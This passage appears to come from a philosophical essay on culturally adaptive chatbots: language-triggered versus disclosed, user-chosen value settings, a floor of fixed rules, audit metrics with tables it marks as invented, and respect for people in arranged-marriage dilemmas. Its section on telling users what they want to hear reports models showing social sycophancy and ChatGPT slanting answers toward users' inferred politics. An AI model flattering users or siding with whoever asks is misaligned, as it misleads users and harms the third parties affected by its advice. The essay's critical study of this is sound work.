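Disclosure answers the complaint about secrecy almost by definition. If a notice names the perspective and offers the default verdict, the father can learn by reading it that his answer depends on a ranking of values and that other users may get the opposite answer.

Disclosure alone doesn't answer the complaint about arbitrariness. In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines a law that bans abortion for women born in even years and allows it for women born in odd ones. This would give each side of a divided public about half of what it wants, but most people would find it absurd, because no principle about abortion makes a woman's birth year relevant. Publishing the law wouldn't make it less arbitrary. Dworkin argues that a state should instead apply one coherent set of principles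 to everyone, an ideal he calls integrity.

Adapting to the language of the prompt resembles the birth-year law because both make the outcome depend on something irrelevant. No view about parents, money or pregnancy makes the ultimatum reasonable in Chinese and wrong in English. With a setting, the verdict depends instead on how the user's chosen perspective ranks loyalty and equal treatment, which is relevant to it. The model can then follow one rule for every user. It answers from the perspective the user has chosen, or gives the default answer if the user hasn't chosen one.

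The labelled verdicts also don't contradict each other. The same person could believe both "if family loyalty comes first, the parents acted reasonably" and "if equal treatment comes first, they acted wrongly". Dworkin was writing about governments, which can force people to obey, so his standard may be stricter than a chatbot needs to meet. But explicit adaptation seems to meet it anyway, provided that the prompt's language has no effect once the user has chosen a setting. If it does, the verdict still depends partly on something arbitrary that the notice doesn't disclose.

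### Testing for a remaining language effect

Researchers could test this by asking the same questions in each language under each setting, and again with no setting. They should also ask each question in a second wording in the same language, to see how many verdicts change with any rewording. They could then calculate:

remaining language effect = flip rate when only the language changes − flip rate when only the wording changes

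setting effect = flip rate when only the setting changes − flip rate when only the wording changes

This table shows invented results for three models on 200 dilemmas in English and Chinese. The two settings are "family loyalty first" and "equal treatment first".

| What changes between the two answers (invented flip rates) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 5% | 5% | 5% |
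| Language, with loyalty first | 6% | 6% | 20% |
| Language, with equal treatment first | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Language, with no setting | 18% | 6% | 19% |
| Setting, in English | 38% | 7% | 38% |
| Setting, in Chinese | 36% | 6% | 12% |

Once a user has chosen a setting, Model A behaves as explicit adaptation requires. Its default still changes with the language of the prompt, so the consistency objection applies for users who never choose a setting. Model B is consistent only because the settings have no effect on it.

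Model C follows the settings in English but mostly ignores them in Chinese, so its verdicts must depend partly on the language of the prompt. Changing the setting flips 38% of its verdicts in English and 12% in Chinese. The percentages of verdicts that differ between the two languages under each setting must then add up to at least 26 (38 minus 12), and they add up to 29. A setting that works much better in one language than another therefore can't pass the test.

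With 200 dilemmas, a flip rate of 6% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so Model A's results under the two settings are compatible with either no language effect or a small one. Measuring the remaining effect to within 1 point would take roughly 4,000 dilemmas, about twice as many as Li and colleagues collected.

Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, ran an experiment close to this one, but with questions about everyday knowledge instead of morality. In their opening example, a model knows that the user is British, but answers a question about literature with Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish. They tested three open models in eight languages and measured agreement between the languages with a score that corrects for chance:

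agreement score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If 70% of pairs of answers matched and chance would produce 30%, the score would be 0.57. An invalid answer counts as disagreeing with every other answer, so a model can't raise its score by giving invalid answers. The persona column in this table is an average over eight stated nationalities.

| Model | No persona | Nationality stated | After consistency training, no persona |
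|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.309 | 0.324 | 0.405 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.409 | 0.424 | 0.484 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.581 | 0.618 | 0.658 |

Stating the user's nationality raised the agreement only by amounts close to the measurement error. Training worked better. Resck and colleagues asked each question in all eight languages, took the most common answer, and trained the model to prefer it in every language.

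But a model that gives a Mexican user the American answer in every language is consistent, so they also checked whether answers matched the stated nationality. For Llama, training lowered the share of matching answers from 49.9% to 43.1%, though a modified method recovered most of the loss. The other two models changed less. Developers who train only for consistency could end up with something like Model B.

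The method would be harder to defend for moral questions. If a model faulted the parents in five of eight languages, training would teach it to fault them in all eight, and the only justification would be that most of its own answers already did. Resck and colleagues warn that someone could use the method to impose one culture's answers everywhere. They recommend it only where a stated persona defines which culture the answer should fit.

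For values, there is some evidence of the unequal steering in Model C. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, gave six models from OpenAI and DeepSeek a questionnaire based on Hofstede's dimensions and compared the answers with published scores for the United States and China. Naming China in the instructions brought the answers in English 29.8% closer to China's scores, but the answers in Chinese only 7.5% closer. The answers in Chinese had less room to improve because they started closer, but they also ended up farther away, with a total distance of 1,059 points across the six models, against 948 in English. The same instruction therefore produced different values in the two languages.

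Luther and Brown asked the models what the average person feels rather than asking for advice. In Jeripity Venkata's audit of advice, the prompt's language had only small effects when a country was stated. None of these experiments used a setting that names values directly, such as "family loyalty first", and most of the models are old, so one might work better in a current model. Explicit adaptation answers the complaints about secrecy and arbitrariness as a design, but until someone tests this, we won't know whether it works in practice.

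### When agreement is a distortion

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, argue that whether a model should give the same answer in every language depends on the subject. Consistency is a sign of robustness when people can check the answer, but it may be a distortion when the answer rests on social norms, because it can erase real differences between societies.

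Researchers asked gpt-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, whether 13 kinds of behaviour are ever justifiable, using the languages and wording of two large international surveys. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's answers differed much less between countries than people's answers do. People in nearly every country reject political violence, but the model's answers on it varied more widely and were generally more permissive. The finding on political violence comes from a single survey question, so it needs repeating. If it holds, the model understated how much societies disagree on the first five issues and overstated how much they disagree on political violence, which should concern both universalists and pluralists.

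*Lessons Without Borders?* found a similar uniformity in the morals that models drew from stories. With nearly all the models, the morals for a given story were more alike across languages than the ones people wrote. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in GPT-4o's moral in 12 of 14 languages. (*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) also reports that two smaller models varied more than people did, but attributes this to poor answers, not cultural sensitivity.)

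A setting lets culture affect an answer without relying on the prompt's language, so these results are not a problem for consistency. But users who don't choose a setting would all get the same default, so the worry about erasing cultural differences remains for them.

Researchers testing for a language effect should therefore report results by subject. On divorce, changing the setting should change many verdicts, while changing the language should change no more than rewording does. On political violence, neither the setting nor the language should have much effect on the verdicts.

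### A floor that no setting can lower

Universalists will insist that on some questions a model should give the same verdict whatever perspective the user has chosen, because disclosing the perspective doesn't correct a wrong answer. If a model told a husband that he may hit his wife, a notice naming the perspective he chose would not protect her.

One solution is to treat the developer's list of fixed rules as a floor, which no language or setting can change:

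verdict = the fixed answer, if the floor covers the question

verdict = f(question, setting), if it doesn't

Few people would object to a floor that covers murder, torture, slavery and forced marriage. Including equality would be more contentious. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) requires free consent to marriage and gives husbands and wives equal rights within it. Saudi Arabia abstained from the vote, partly because of the articles on marriage and on changing one's religion. In 1947, the American Anthropological Association had warned that such a declaration might express only the values of Western Europe and America.

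The paternity test shows why the size of the floor matters. A narrow floor would stop the model from telling the parents that they may take a DNA sample from the girlfriend without her consent, but would still let it say that they may attach a condition to their own money. A wider floor that included equal treatment within families might decide the case against the parents whatever setting the user chose. Each standard added to the floor brings explicit adaptation closer to giving every user the same verdict.

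Developers could limit the floor to standards that people in nearly every society accept. Rejecting political violence would qualify, judging by the surveys that Vicario and colleagues used. But a floor based on agreement would not protect groups that most societies mistreat, even though they need protection most.

The firmness of a model's answers is an even worse guide to which standards are universal. In the languages of nearly every country, gpt-4o-mini's answers were stricter about fare dodging and cheating on taxes than those of the people surveyed there. But it would be odd to call the rule against fare dodging as universal as the ban on torture.

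A more promising criterion is what an answer permits the user to do to someone else. The floor could rule out any answer that approves of using force against people or overriding their consent about their own bodies and marriages. A woman could still get advice that supports leaving her job for her family, since the sacrifice would be her own. This criterion isn't neutral either, because it puts individual consent above family authority. Developers who adopt it would have to defend that ranking openly, and some users will reject it.

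A committed universalist won't be satisfied with a floor alone. If the parents really did wrong the girlfriend, telling the father that they acted reasonably is a mistake, even if the question is above the floor. The pluralist can reply that a model can give a labelled verdict without claiming that the perspective is correct, just as a teacher can explain what Kant would say about a lie without agreeing with Kant. But students ask about Kant to learn what Kant thought, while the father is asking what to do about his money, and he may well act on the answer despite the label.

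The pluralist's better argument is that where defensible priorities lead to opposite decisions, the developer's single verdict could also be wrong, and it would then mislead every user who asked. With a setting, users can at least compare verdicts and see which values they depend on. The universalist might answer that if the right verdict is in doubt, the model should say so, not let the father choose his own. That seems right if he changes the setting because he dislikes the default, but it is much less convincing if he has held the same priorities for years and accepts them when they count against him.

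### People who did not choose the setting

In the paternity-test case, the father can agree to advice based on family loyalty, but he can't agree to it for the girlfriend, who may lose help with her rent and medical care if he acts on it. By contrast, when a woman chooses a perspective and asks whether to give up her own job, she is the person a bad answer would harm most.

This problem is more serious in one of the dilemmas in Jeripity Venkata's audit, where the user discovers that a close relative is doing serious, continuing harm to people outside the family, and reporting it would bring shame on the family. The audit's benchmark for this dilemma, taken from a survey question about obedience, is a strongly collectivist 1.61 for Nigeria and a fully individualist 5.00 for Germany. A model trained to match these figures would presumably lean towards protecting the relative in Nigeria and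 reporting him in Germany. The harm to the victims would be the same in both countries, but a measure of the user's values doesn't include it.

Defenders of settings can point out that people have always been able to get partisan advice. The parents could ask an uncle who shares their views, and nobody thinks the girlfriend should be able to veto what he tells them. But if they show her a screenshot from a chatbot, she may take it for an impartial judgment against her, especially if they cropped out the notice.

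Stating the condition in the verdict would help, for example "If protecting the family comes first, it was reasonable to ask for a test." The parents could show her this sentence without revealing their stored settings, and she could see which assumption to dispute.

The model should also explain the other side's strongest claim, whichever setting the user chooses. For the father, it might point out that the girlfriend has reason to hear the demand as an accusation and may have no other way to pay her rent. He could still insist on the test, but he might pay the rent until the result arrives. Someone who puts loyalty first can still care about harm to people outside the family, so this would fit the perspective he chose.

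Explicit adaptation may still give the son and his parents opposite verdicts, as language-triggered adaptation does, but it lets them see why. They could ask the model again under each other's settings, then argue about how much loyalty should count instead of whose chatbot was right. Seeing why isn't enough for the victims in the reporting dilemma, so the floor has to protect other people when a verdict would leave them exposed to serious harm.

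### Telling users what they want to hear

A values setting could also become a way to flatter users. Models already tend to side with the person asking. Reddit users faulted 53.6% of the narrators in Li and colleagues' collection, while the models faulted about 40% on average. Li and colleagues link this leniency to research on "social sycophancy", in which models approve of users' actions, even harmful ones. One study they cite, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues in *Science* in 2026, reports that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to act for others' benefit and more dependent on the AI.

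Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether ChatGPT adapts its answers to a user's politics when it has only inferred them. They used its memory feature or custom instructions to give it four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters in the US, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without mentioning a party. They then asked it eight other questions in new conversations.

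When asked for three ways to improve the world, the model included border enforcement and church programmes if its custom instructions were conservative, and climate action and universal education if they were liberal. The instructions only stated opinions and didn't ask for political advice. The model's answers about the effects of climate change were much the same under both sets of instructions.

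The experiment was small, with only one answer per condition to most questions, so chance probably explains some of the differences. For the Republican persona, answers based on memory and answers based on custom instructions had a wording overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, no higher than the overlap between answers for opposite personas (0.24). The evidence for a political slant is therefore mostly the researchers' reading of the answers. They recommend that chatbots not personalize answers when people are looking for information.

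If their reading is right, user control alone won't prevent flattery, because the slant also appeared when the opinions were in custom instructions, which users write themselves. This is another reason for a setting to separate facts about the user from the perspective she wants. Jeripity Venkata blurs this distinction by calling GPT-5.4's tendency to follow the stated country, whatever the prompt's language, "sycophancy to stated identity". Following the user's statement and ignoring the language is close to what explicit adaptation requires. It becomes sycophancy if the user mentions Nigeria only to explain where she lives and the model responds with what Nigerians supposedly want to hear.

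A model that follows a perspective faithfully will sometimes tell users things they dislike. Researchers could check this by writing the paternity-test story twice with the same facts, once as told by the parents and once as told by the girlfriend, and asking each time whether the parents acted wrongly:

f(parents' version, setting) = f(girlfriend's version, setting)

If the model defends the parents when they ask and faults them when she asks, it is adapting its answer to the person asking instead of applying the chosen perspective. A loyalty-first setting should sometimes lead the model to criticize the user who chose it. For example, a son who left his sister to look after their father alone should probably hear that he let them both down.

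Asking users for their priorities in each case also risks flattery. The father can easily guess which answer favours him. The chatbot could ask for his priorities before giving any verdict, and mention in the notice if he changed them afterwards. He could still answer strategically, but he would find it harder to believe that the verdict was independent of what he wanted.

### Auditing many settings

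The number of conditions an auditor has to check grows quickly. With 20 languages and 10 named settings plus the default, there are 220 combinations. Testing each on 500 dilemmas in two wordings would take 220,000 answers. That is about twice the roughly 105,000 calls to language models in Li and colleagues' study, so a large company could afford it.

To find out whether an effect came from the language of the prompt or the language of the reasoning, the auditor would have to vary the two separately. With 20 languages, that makes 400 combinations for each setting, though by Li and colleagues' formula of 3n − 2 for n languages, 58 would be enough.

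A model that passes an audit on one set of questions may fail on another. Four of the nine models that Li and colleagues tested fully were about equally sensitive to story language and reasoning language on the Reddit posts, but more sensitive to story language on the Chinese-origin dilemmas. An auditor would therefore need questions on several subjects. People who hold each perspective would also have to judge whether the answers represent it fairly. Counting verdicts can't replace their judgment, which is probably the most expensive part of the audit.

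Settings that users write themselves are even harder to audit, because there is no complete list of them to test. Auditors could test the default and the floor thoroughly and sample the rest. To test the floor, they should write settings designed to defeat it, such as one describing a tradition in which wives must obey their husbands, and check whether the model ever approves of a husband using force against his wife.

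A model that adapts to the language of the prompt also has many conditions to audit, even though it has no settings menu. Its developers may not know which verdicts change, and a user who complains about an answer may not think to mention which language she used. If every answer were labeled with the setting that applied, she could report the setting along with her question, and an auditor could try to reproduce the verdict.

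## Does disclosed, user-chosen adaptation answer the respect objection?

A model could pass all of these audits and still show some users less respect than others. If it ranks independence above family duty by default in every language, its verdicts are consistent, but people who rank family duty higher have to put up with someone else's ranking.

### Recognition and the context of choice

In *The Politics of Recognition*, the philosopher Charles Taylor argues that people work out who they are partly through how others see them. A society that keeps presenting a demeaning picture of a group can harm the group's members, because some of them come to believe it. Taylor concedes that the size of this effect is debatable. One chatbot reply is unlikely to damage anyone's sense of self, but a model that tells millions of people that their families' customs are a mistake comes closer to what he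 describes.

Taylor contrasts two ideas of equal respect. One is to give everyone the same rights and ignore their differences, and the other is to acknowledge what is distinctive about a person or a people. Defenders of the second complain that supposedly neutral rules usually come from the dominant culture. In Taylor's words, such rules may be "a particularism masquerading as the universal". A model that gives users everywhere the same verdict on marriage is open to the same charge.

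Will Kymlicka reaches a similar conclusion by a more individualist route in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010) explains that Taylor thinks some cultural goods are valuable in themselves, while Kymlicka values cultures for what they do for individuals, as "contexts of choice" that give people meaningful options and ways to pursue and revise their goals. Another entry in the encyclopedia quotes his definition of a "societal culture", which covers everything from education and work to religion and private life.

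Kymlicka next argues from fairness. Nobody chooses the culture they are born into, but members of a minority have to struggle for access to theirs, while the majority gets it without effort. A state can't stay neutral, because it has to run its schools in some language and close its offices on somebody's holidays. A chatbot developer is in a similar position, since its model has to respond even when the user hasn't chosen a perspective.

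The comparison with a state is imperfect because Kymlicka writes about minorities within a country, and Hindi speakers are not a small minority in India. They may still be a minority in a model's training data. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, report that over 93% of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was in English. When they asked it in 2021 to summarize texts from several cultures, it recast Australia's gun policy as a threat to liberty. Developers have changed their methods considerably since then, so this shows where the worry came from more than how current models behave.

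### Respect for persons

Liberals can accept all of this and still insist that we owe respect to persons rather than cultures. In *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, the political theorist Susan Moller Okin (1998) uses this principle against arguments for group rights, including Kymlicka's. She argues that defenders of group rights overlook inequality within the group, much of it at home. Kymlicka opposes groups that openly restrict their members' freedom, but a daughter with full formal rights can still have no say in her household.

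Okin also explains why cultural claims affect women more than men. Most cultures have many norms about marriage, sex, children and inheritance, so a policy of deferring to culture mostly means deferring on these subjects. She notes that male elites around the world often answer criticism of how they treat women with "But this is our culture".

In a 2001 talk, *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, Okin adds that governments accept cultural excuses more readily for the unequal treatment of women than for racial discrimination or whaling. A developer could easily repeat this pattern by keeping the model's judgments on race fixed while letting its judgments on marriage vary by culture.

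Critics reply that Okin relies on stereotypes herself. The literary theorist Homi Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, accuses her of drawing "monolithic" pictures of minority cultures from criminal cases in which defendants cited their culture. A model could make the same mistake by treating every woman who mentions an arranged marriage as a victim. Okin's principle doesn't require that assumption, because if we owe respect to persons, we also owe it to a woman who wants her parents to choose her husband.

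### One question from three women

Suppose a woman writes in Hindi, "My parents have found a man for me to marry. I've met him twice and he seems kind. Should I say yes?" She is an adult and can safely refuse, so this is an arranged marriage, not a forced one. Suppose also that most people in her community think a daughter should accept a suitable match unless she has a serious reason not to. The model's default standard is that nobody should marry someone they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

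Three women might send this message. Asha agrees with her community. Meera doesn't, and wants to choose her own husband or stay single. Kavita hasn't made up her mind.

| Policy | Asha (agrees) | Meera (disagrees) | Kavita (undecided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed verdict | Reads that her standard is wrong, however politely | Gets advice she agrees with | Reads one side as if it were the answer |
| Language-triggered adaptation | Gets advice she agrees with, but doesn't know that her language caused it | Reads that she should accept, because she wrote in Hindi | Reads the community's side as if it were the answer |
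| Explicit adaptation, no setting chosen | Same verdict as under the fixed-verdict policy | Gets advice she agrees with | Reads one side, but can look up others |
| Explicit adaptation, setting chosen | Gets labelled advice based on her own standard | Can make sure that her standard applies | Has to pick a standard before she knows which one she holds |
| Overton default | Finds her view among several and can ask for a recommendation | Finds her view among several and can ask for a recommendation | Gets arguments she can compare |

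Under a uniform or fixed-verdict policy, Asha has the complaint Taylor describes. She asked about one man, and the answer implies that her parents and most of her friends married the wrong way. A fixed verdict in favour of accepting would give Meera the complaint instead.

Taylor gives Asha a reason to reject language-triggered adaptation, even though it seems kinder to her. He thinks we should presume that another culture has something valuable to teach us, then study it to find out whether it does. He writes that giving a favourable judgment on demand is "an act of breathtaking condescension". If a model approves of Asha's marriage because she typed in Hindi, its approval isn't based on her reasons.

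The same policy treats Meera worse, because it gives her the values she is trying to get away from. She may have turned to a chatbot because it wasn't a relative. This is a realistic risk, since Jeripity Venkata's audit found that Hindi prompts drew more family-minded advice than prompts in other local languages.

A model that adapts explicitly can avoid the condescension by stating the condition its answer depends on. When it tells Asha, "If your parents' judgment comes first, you have good reason to accept," it explains what follows from her own priority without pretending to have studied arranged marriage and found it admirable.

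A setting helps Kavita least. In Taylor's account, people define themselves in conversation with those close to them, and sometimes in struggle against what those people want them to be. Kavita is still doing this, but a settings menu would require her to choose her values before she has worked them out. If she skips the menu, she may adopt the default view simply because it is the first confident opinion she reads from outside her family.

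### Leaving a perspective

User choice works best for people who reject their community's majority view. The model doesn't use Meera's language to assign her values, and if she tries a family-first perspective, she can switch it off herself.

Kymlicka defends a group's rights against the larger society, which he calls "external protections", but rejects its rights against its own members, which he calls "internal restrictions". When Asha chooses a perspective, she protects herself from the developer's values and restricts nobody else. If the developer instead made family duty the default for everyone who writes in Hindi, it would protect the community's values but restrict Meera.

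Feminist critics object that protecting a group from outsiders often strengthens its leaders against its weaker members. A right to self-government, for example, may let leaders adopt membership rules that discriminate against women. Software makes it easier to protect a group without restricting its members, because Asha's setting needn't affect what Meera reads.

Disclosed, user-chosen adaptation answers the respect objection only if the person who chooses the setting is also the person asking. A father who pays for the phone could turn on "family duty first" and check later that it is still on. If Meera shares the phone with her brother, he could see a notice that she has turned the setting off, which she may want to hide. She needs to be able to ask for another perspective in a single private conversation without changing anything stored in the account.

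Leaving a perspective is also far easier than leaving a marriage. Okin draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that how easily people can leave a relationship affects how much say they have in it. By her account, a Muslim husband in India in 2001 could divorce his wife whenever he liked, while a wife needed serious grounds and a religious judge's permission. (India has since changed parts of this law.) She concludes that this difference must give the husband more power throughout the marriage.

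The model should therefore tell all three women to find out what would happen to their money, home and children if the marriage failed. This advice concerns their circumstances, so it belongs in the answer whichever perspective they choose. Asha can use what she learns to protect herself and still accept the match.

### The burden of asking

Under explicit adaptation, Meera gets useful advice immediately because she agrees with the default. Asha first has to notice that the answer rests on someone else's values, find the setting and describe her own values. If the developer had chosen a family-first default, Meera would have to do this work instead.

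The philosopher Peter Jones, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two kinds of burden on religious people. Intrinsic burdens, such as fasting, are imposed by the religion. Extrinsic burdens arise when a believer's duties conflict with outside rules, such as a school's ban on headscarves. Liberal defenders of multiculturalism think believers should bear intrinsic burdens themselves but have a claim to help with extrinsic ones. Asha's burden is extrinsic, because her values don't require her to fill in a form to get advice that takes them seriously.

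Brian Barry, a critic of multiculturalism, would probably see no injustice here. He argues that equality requires a fair range of opportunities, and that culture affects only whether people are willing to take them. On this view, Asha has the same opportunity as Meera because everyone can open the settings menu. David Miller replies that people don't really have an opportunity if taking it is too burdensome.

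Changing a setting may take only a few clicks, but that small effort can be enough to keep most people reading what the default gives them. Suppose, using invented figures, that the default suits 80% of a model's English-speaking users and 30% of its Hindi-speaking users, and that one in ten of the users it doesn't suit changes the setting and gets suitable advice. Then 18% of the English speakers and 63% of the Hindi speakers would still get advice that doesn't suit them.

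| | English speakers | Hindi speakers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No setting | 20% | 70% | 50 points |
| Setting in a menu, used by 10% of those who need it | 18% | 63% | 45 points |
| Question put to everyone, answered by 90% of those who need it | 2% | 7% | 5 points |

A setting that few people use leaves nearly all of the inequality in place, even if it works perfectly for those who use it. The company could truthfully say that every user has a choice, even though most Hindi speakers would still get advice based on values they don't share.

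The default also suggests what is normal. The encyclopedia makes this point about states that arrange the working week and public holidays around one religion's calendar. A menu that lists "Standard" first and "Indian" below it likewise implies that Indian values depart from the norm. Johnson and colleagues compare bias to the vantage point of a photograph, which a photographer can't remove but viewers can identify. The menu could make its default identifiable too, for example by labeling it "Personal choice first (used unless you change it)". Meera would then learn that the answer she likes depends on a ranking of values.

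### Better ways to ask

The simplest remedy is for the chatbot to ask all users about their values, whatever language they write in. If it asks only those who write in Hindi, it treats English speakers as people without a culture. A woman in Ohio who asks in English whether to accept a marriage proposal might want her parents' approval more than anything else, and a guess based on her language would miss that.

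Users should be asked about their values, not their nationality. Models tend to caricature a country when a user names one. Better training might reduce this, but "Indian" would still be a poor description of what Asha, Meera and Kavita want. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to treating cultures as separate wholes, because people build their lives from many sources and efforts to preserve a culture risk privileging one supposedly pure version of it. Asha might want her parents to choose her husband and also want to finish her engineering degree first. She could select both preferences from a list of values, whereas a list of countries would make her accept a whole set of values at once.

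Kymlicka replies to Waldron that borrowed options become meaningful only once they enter the shared practices and language of a particular society. This is a good reason for the model to know what an engagement involves in Asha's community, which relatives will expect to be consulted, and how families there discuss a refusal. The model can get that context from her location and her description of her family without using either to decide which values the answer should favour.

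Stored values can be wrong for a particular case, so when an answer depends on values, the model could instead ask a short question. It could ask Kavita, "What matters most to you in this decision?" The suggested answers should include her parents' judgment, her own feelings about the man, her plans for work, and "I'm not sure yet", which would be her honest answer.

If the user mentions pressure, the model should first ask, "Could you say no?" Her answer distinguishes an arranged marriage from a forced one, and if the developer's floor covers forced marriage, the model needs that answer before it applies any perspective. It should ask because of what she wrote, not because she wrote in Hindi. Asking every woman who writes in Hindi would suggest that her family is probably coercing her, which is the kind of picture Bhabha objects to.

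Clarifying questions delay the answer, and people in distress may not want to answer them. The model will also fail to detect some value questions, as GPT-5.2 did. The choice of default still matters because the user then gets the default verdict without being asked.

An Overton default would reduce the damage, because someone who ignores the question or is never asked would read the reasonable views instead of a single verdict. For Kavita, the answer could explain why some women are glad their parents chose for them, for example because both families help when a couple is in trouble, and why others regret not having chosen for themselves. It could also suggest a step that makes sense on either view, such as meeting the man several more times before deciding.

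This default is also fairer, because Asha and Meera would both have to ask if they wanted a recommendation. Meera would lose the immediate advice she had under the fixed-verdict policy, and some users will find having to ask annoying. But this is easier to justify than making only the users who disagree with the developer do extra work.

Even an Overton default isn't neutral. It presents the marriage as a decision with several reasonable answers, and some parents believe that a daughter has no business weighing their choice against alternatives. They could fairly call the format itself liberal. Taylor would agree that it isn't neutral, since he calls liberalism "a fighting creed" and says it shouldn't claim complete cultural neutrality, but he doesn't conclude that liberals must give way. A developer can defend the format by pointing out that the woman asking is the one who has to live in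 the marriage, but should admit that this puts her judgment ahead of her parents' authority.

### Cultural alignment as a two-way process

These remedies resemble a proposal by Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*. They object to the usual method of fitting a model to a country's values as measured by surveys, because people's values depend on the situation, including what they are using the AI system for, and the model's answers depend on how people use it. They want developers to ask which values matter for each system, such as one for therapy or education, and to align the model through interactions that users help to shape.

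They support the claim about interaction with a small test of GPT-4o. The model answered 72 two-option survey questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. It either picked an option directly, reasoned before picking, or expressed its opinion in a scenario such as a radio interview. The researchers then scored how similar its answers were to survey responses from each country, with higher scores meaning more similar.

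| | Direct choice | Reasoning first | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| China | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Japan | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| India | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The table supports a weaker claim than Bravansky and colleagues' conclusion that interaction patterns "fundamentally shape" cultural alignment. For India, the format changed the score by at most 0.05, and the margins of error overlap. India also scored 0.08 below the United States in every format. The scenario scores leave out about a third of the answers, because another model couldn't classify them as choosing either option.

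No users took part in the test, either. The researchers designed all three formats, so the results don't show what would happen if users shaped the interaction. The proposal is still appealing for Kavita, because a conversation could adjust as her view develops. But if each user shapes only her own conversation, the company still decides what everyone reads first.

### Do communities have a claim on the default?

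Taylor's discussion of Quebec suggests why individual choice might not be enough. The province's government keeps French available for people who want to use it, but it also tries to ensure that future generations will still think of themselves as French speakers. Taylor argues that offering options to existing individuals doesn't capture this goal, because the community wants to continue and individual choices can't secure that.

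A setting makes Asha's values available to users who select them. But users who never choose get the default, and they include teenagers who are still working out what they think about marriage. If the default favours choosing one's own husband, it could gradually make that view seem normal to them. Members of Asha's community could therefore claim a say in what the default is, as well as having their values offered as an option.

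Another argument for giving communities a say doesn't depend on preserving any culture. Political philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, hold that people are unfree when someone else has arbitrary power over them, even if that person treats them well. Hindi speakers who rely on a foreign company's chatbot are in a mild version of this position, because the company could change the chatbot's default on marriage overnight without giving them a say.

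The difficulty is deciding who speaks for Hindi speakers. Quebec has an elected legislature, and Taylor defends its collective goals only if it protects fundamental rights and respects people who don't share those goals. Hindi speakers have no such body, and they differ in religion, caste, region and class. A government can't solve this problem merely by commissioning its own version of a chatbot and claiming to represent them. Group leaders may also exaggerate how much their members agree, because appearing united helps them win concessions from outsiders.

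Okin insists that anyone claiming rights for a group should make sure its women are consulted, not just its elders or men. Theorists such as Seyla Benhabib and Sarah Song propose open discussion among the people a practice affects, with special weight for the women at the centre of the conflict. For the marriage question, a developer could ask Hindi-speaking women to review the model's answers. The reviewers should include women who are happy in arranged marriages, women who refused one and women who have divorced. If they disagree about what a fair answer includes, the model should describe the disagreement in its answer.

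Communities could reasonably shape the model's manners, its examples, its account of local law and custom, and how it describes each perspective. They could also add arguments that outsiders had missed. They shouldn't be able to assign a verdict to members who haven't asked for it, or to remove the views of their own dissenters. This follows Kymlicka's distinction, since it protects the community from a developer's ignorance without giving the community's leaders power over Meera.

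People who want their way of life to continue may find this inadequate, because a fair description of arranged marriage doesn't persuade any daughter to accept one. Families, schools and temples can do the persuading, and they have far more influence over her than a chatbot should have. But if a chatbot shouldn't recruit Kavita for her parents' way of life, it shouldn't recruit her for the developer's either, and a default that tells every daughter to choose for herself comes close to doing that.
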